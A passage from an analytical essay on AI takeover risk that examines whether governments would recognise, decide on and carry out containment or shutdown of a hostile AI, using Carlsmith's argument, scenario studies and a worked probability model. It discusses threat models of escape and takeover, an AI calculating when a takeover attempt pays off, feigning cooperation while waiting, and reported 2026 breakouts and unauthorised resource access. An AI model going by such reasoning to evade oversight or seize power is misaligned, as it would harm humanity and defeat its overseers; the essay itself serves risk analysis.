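In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not say which premises had changed. If he changed only the fifth, he must have raised it from 40 per cent to at least 78 per cent. The premise is still in his argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which cites his 2021 and 2025 versions, words it as "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity." It also explains that the case for expecting AI to seek power rests on power being useful for many goals. That gives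 an AI a reason to try to take over but doesn't show whether governments would stop it, so the disempowerment premise needs a separate argument.

For most of his report, Carlsmith assumes that people would not let an AI keep power it had taken. He briefly considers an exception in which an AI has made so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might decide that this would be too damaging and end up sharing power with the AI. He thinks this would already be dire and might not last, because the AI would still have reasons to want more power. He doesn't estimate how likely people are to make that choice, although much of the fifth premise could depend on it.

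### Newer analyses

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI depends on governments in two ways. It assumes that people would keep resisting, which the Existential Risk Observatory disputes. In the study's analysis, an AI would also need access to critical systems, and firms and governments choose whether to grant that access. The arithmetic in Vermeer's Scientific American essay covers survivors and greenhouse gases, and RAND did not estimate the probability that officials would keep AI out of the power grid.

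*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has two endings that depend on one decision by a committee of company leaders and government officials. The members have inconclusive evidence that their best AI is working against them, and they know that a Chinese project is close behind. In one ending, they keep using the AI, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, confirm their suspicions and shut the AI down, and humanity survives.

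The scenario gives much more weight to whether officials decide in time than to whether a shutdown would work. If the system had already copied itself to other countries, the cautious vote might have achieved little. Its authors say that the happier ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. They have since moved their timelines later, but that isn't evidence of how a committee would vote.

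*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats state behaviour as the main uncertainty. It sets out four scenarios for the development of advanced AI and the geopolitical response to it, and urges the American national security community to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. If that capability does not yet exist, an analyst cannot assume that a frightened government would use it.

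Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what they call the shutdown assumption. People who say we could always switch off a dangerous AI assume that its activity can be "identified in time, localized to accessible components, and interrupted" without creating a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this is often true of a single model on known machines, but it may be false if other systems carry on the same process or if a hospital cannot function without the AI. A company may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but no workable way of managing without it.

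These analyses do not estimate how often the assumption about state behaviour fails, but they do separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An emergency shutdown could reduce the first kind of risk but would do much less about the second, because there might never be an obvious emergency. An analysis that considers only sudden attacks will therefore overestimate how much safety a good emergency response can provide.

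### Would states do whatever survival required?

The optimistic argument is that an AI takeover is unlikely because governments have made terrible sacrifices when they believed their survival was at stake, and because an AI would depend on infrastructure they can shut down. Few researchers defend the argument in this strong form. Carlsmith quotes a milder version from 2020 by Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice "well before the point where it's catastrophic" and would presumably stop building such systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI to spread slowly through the most consequential parts of the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt.

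Carlsmith thinks that a frightening failure could lead to bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He points out that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning despite their potential benefits. But he also compares AI to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

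Pessimists give several reasons why states might fail. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions can improve and still fall behind the systems they regulate. Carlsmith emphasises division, because the least cautious developers can put pressure on everyone else. He also expects more capable systems to cause fewer visible incidents, which could make the problem look solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligence to avoid open conflict until it can win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that comes to depend on AI so heavily that human influence fades without any attack.

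Most of the pessimists' reasons are compatible with a government being willing to accept almost any loss once it is certain that the alternative is extinction. They doubt that it would be certain early enough to act effectively. Dependence on AI is an exception, because it could make even a fully informed government hesitate. If most people relied on AI for food and medicine, shutting it down might itself threaten their survival.

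The optimists are right that a takeover is not inevitable just because an AI wants power. But their argument shows only that states have a strong motive to respond, and they may still lack information, legal authority or a measure that works.

### A four-factor model

Suppose a hostile AI is spreading, and governments can contain it only if four things happen:

- They recognise the threat in time (0.6).
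- Someone with the authority to act makes a decision (0.7).
- Leaders are willing to bear the cost (0.8).
- The measure works (0.3).

The chance of containment is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if any previous steps have succeeded.

| Change | Chance of containment |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Leaders are always willing | 13% |
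| Someone always decides with authority | 14% |
| Governments always recognise the threat | 17% |
| The measure works twice as often | 20% |
| Recognition, authority and willingness are all certain | 30% |

With these numbers, whether a president would accept mass deaths matters less than whether the shutdown would work. Even if governments acted perfectly, such an unreliable shutdown would give at most a 30 per cent chance of containment. But this ranking of the two questions depends on the assumed willingness of 0.8. If willingness were 0.2, the chance of containment would be only 2.5 per cent, and raising willingness to 1 would multiply that chance by five.

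The AI might fail even if governments do not contain it, so a 10 per cent chance of containment could leave the chance of extinction below 90 per cent. If only containment by governments could stop it, Carlsmith's fifth premise would have a probability of 90 per cent, and his estimate of the total risk would be 11.6 per cent.

The number of steps can also bias the answer. Carlsmith warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower overall probability. Extra steps make catastrophe look less likely in his argument, but in this model they make containment look less likely. For example, an analyst might split recognition into detection, verification and attribution, and cautiously give each a probability of 0.7. The probability of recognition would fall from 0.6 to 0.34, and the chance of containment to about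 6 per cent, without any new evidence.

### Willingness depends on the measure

Multiplying the four averages is valid only if the factors are independent, and they aren't. Leaders who doubt that a blackout would stop the AI have good reason to refuse to order one. If Gruetzemacher is right that resilience makes leaders more willing to order a shutdown, engineering that makes shutdowns more effective and less deadly would also increase their willingness.

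Suppose that half the time the available measure has a 60 per cent chance of working, and the other half it has none. Leaders always approve the measure when it can work, and approve it 60 per cent of the time when it cannot. Average willingness is still 0.8 and average effectiveness is still 0.3, but the chance of containment is now about 13 per cent, the same as with full willingness. This is because leaders refuse only measures that would have failed, so some of a government's apparent weakness may be good judgement.

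Timing can have the opposite effect. Suppose governments recognise the threat early in 20 per cent of cases, late in 40 per cent, and never in 40 per cent.

| When they recognise it | Share of cases | Willingness | Chance that the measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Late | 40% | 95% | 10% |

The averages are again 0.8 and 0.3, but the chance of containment falls to 7.6 per cent because leaders are most willing when it is nearly too late. Raising late willingness to 100 per cent adds only about 0.1 percentage points to that chance, while raising early willingness to 95 per cent brings it to 12 per cent.

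So it is more useful to ask what sacrifices states would make while the evidence is still disputed and the measure could still work than to ask whether they would make extreme sacrifices to survive. If they would do so only after a visible disaster, their willingness may help very little.

### Could containment deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience and credible containment would discourage a takeover. This depends on deterrence by denial, which works by making an attack unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, for example through nuclear retaliation.

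The threat of punishment seems unlikely to deter an AI. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have little effect on it. Carlsmith adds that an AI might have no "return address" for a retaliatory strike.

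The objection is weaker against deterrence by denial, because an AI that is indifferent to punishment might still not want to waste its chance on a plan that will fail. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 20. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 20 per cent.

However, the AI can make the same calculation as the analyst. If governments have a 10 per cent chance of containing it and nothing else could stop it, its chance of success is 90 per cent. To deter it, governments would need a chance of containment above 80 per cent, which would require each of the four factors to be about 95 per cent. If the AI expected its makers to replace it soon, and so valued continued cooperation at only 2, even factors that high would not deter it.

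An AI system with a 15 per cent chance of success today may also wait because it expects that chance to reach 50 per cent once more factories run on AI. Its makers would see the same good behaviour from a system that had given up or had never wanted power, so decades without an attack would be weak evidence that deterrence was working.

Barrett and Baum include deterrence in their fault tree, but only deterrence of a superintelligence that already has a decisive advantage. They note Bostrom's view that nothing would deter it by then. Gruetzemacher's proposal is more plausible because it applies earlier, while the AI could still lose.

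Deterrence can also conflict with secrecy. An AI can't be deterred by defences it doesn't know about, but Generous and colleagues worry that developers train AI on the methods used to detect malicious behaviour and on public debates about how to respond, which they compare to giving an adversary our war plans. A government could perhaps publicise its grid's manual switches, which work even if the AI knows about them, and keep its detection methods secret. The switches would be worth having even if they deterred nothing, as would the specialist teams and resources that Generous and colleagues want in place before an AI escapes.

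### Asking experts and forecasters

When risk analysts cannot measure a probability, they often ask experts to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used AI test scores to estimate the probability of a specific harm, the successful creation of malware. Their estimates diverged widely, even though malware is much more familiar than an AI takeover. Researchers could use the same method to study how states would respond, by describing a particular warning to emergency officials and asking how likely a minister would be to receive it within a day. If the officials disagreed widely, analysts would at least know that they should not use a single number.

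AI systems agree more closely than human experts on the size of the risk, but their estimates are not necessarily better. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a mean answer of 10.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Of the 241 models, 221 usually named rogue AI as the main cause. Models learn from much of the same text, so their answers are not 241 independent judgements. They may largely be repeating published estimates, along with any unstated assumptions about governments.

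For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

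A similar study could test whether evidence about governments would change either group's estimate, such as evidence that a state had shut down a large data centre within six hours of a warning. If neither group changed its estimate, their disagreement would probably be about AI and not about the state.

People who forecast near-term events accurately may not be good judges of long-term risk. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's follow-up found little relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term existential risk.

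### Testing the steps separately

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance of intervening successfully once it has been detected in time. These correspond fairly closely to the first and last factors in the model. Detection should count as timely only if an effective response is still possible, and researchers have to count false alarms as well as missed threats.

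Recognition has been tested very little. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a way to detect a rogue AI from public information, but evaluates it only through theoretical reasoning and interviews with three experts. All three acknowledged that there was no confirmed case to test it on, and one said that an AI's goals might be entirely alien to human experience. The paper concedes that such a system "can only find what it is designed to look for." It came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Researchers could now run the method on public traces from before the disclosure to see whether it would have raised an alarm and how many harmless events would also have set it off.

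Unannounced drills could test both whether officials recognise a threat and whether they can find someone with the authority to act. An official might receive a realistic report at 3 am and have to find someone who can lawfully order a disconnection, with the drill ending before anything is disconnected. Similar tests in other fields have sometimes had alarming results. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. No government seems to have published the results of an unannounced drill for a rogue AI.

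Surprise drills are also dangerous because staff may mistake them for real emergencies. In January 2018 a supervisor in Hawaii ran an unannounced missile drill, and an employee who thought it was real sent a warning to phones across the state. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction. A drill for a data-centre shutdown would need safeguards against the same mistake.

Passing a handful of drills would not prove much, because a government that responds correctly only 55 per cent of the time would still pass five in a row about once in 20 tries. Drills also can't measure willingness to make the sacrifices a real response would require, because drills don't require them.

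Real incidents do not have this problem, but people can easily reinterpret them afterwards. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing their predictions beforehand. For example, they could estimate the probability that, if an AI agent breaks into a government's system, that government will issue a binding order to the developer within 90 days. If one forecaster says 80 per cent, another says 20 per cent, and no order comes, a standard scoring rule that squares their errors gives them 0.64 and 0.04, where lower is better. One case could be luck, but a dozen would start to show whose assumptions about states were more accurate.

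In his report, Carlsmith thought it plausible that early AI agents would break out of contained environments and gain unauthorised access to resources, and that some developers would push ahead regardless. Such breakouts and unauthorised access had occurred by the summer of 2026. He also thought that serious incidents would probably lead to new laws, recalls or international agreements. By November, governments had promised much more than they had enacted. But Carlsmith gave no dates or probabilities for these responses, and he warned that even his main premises were too imprecise to count as proper forecasts.
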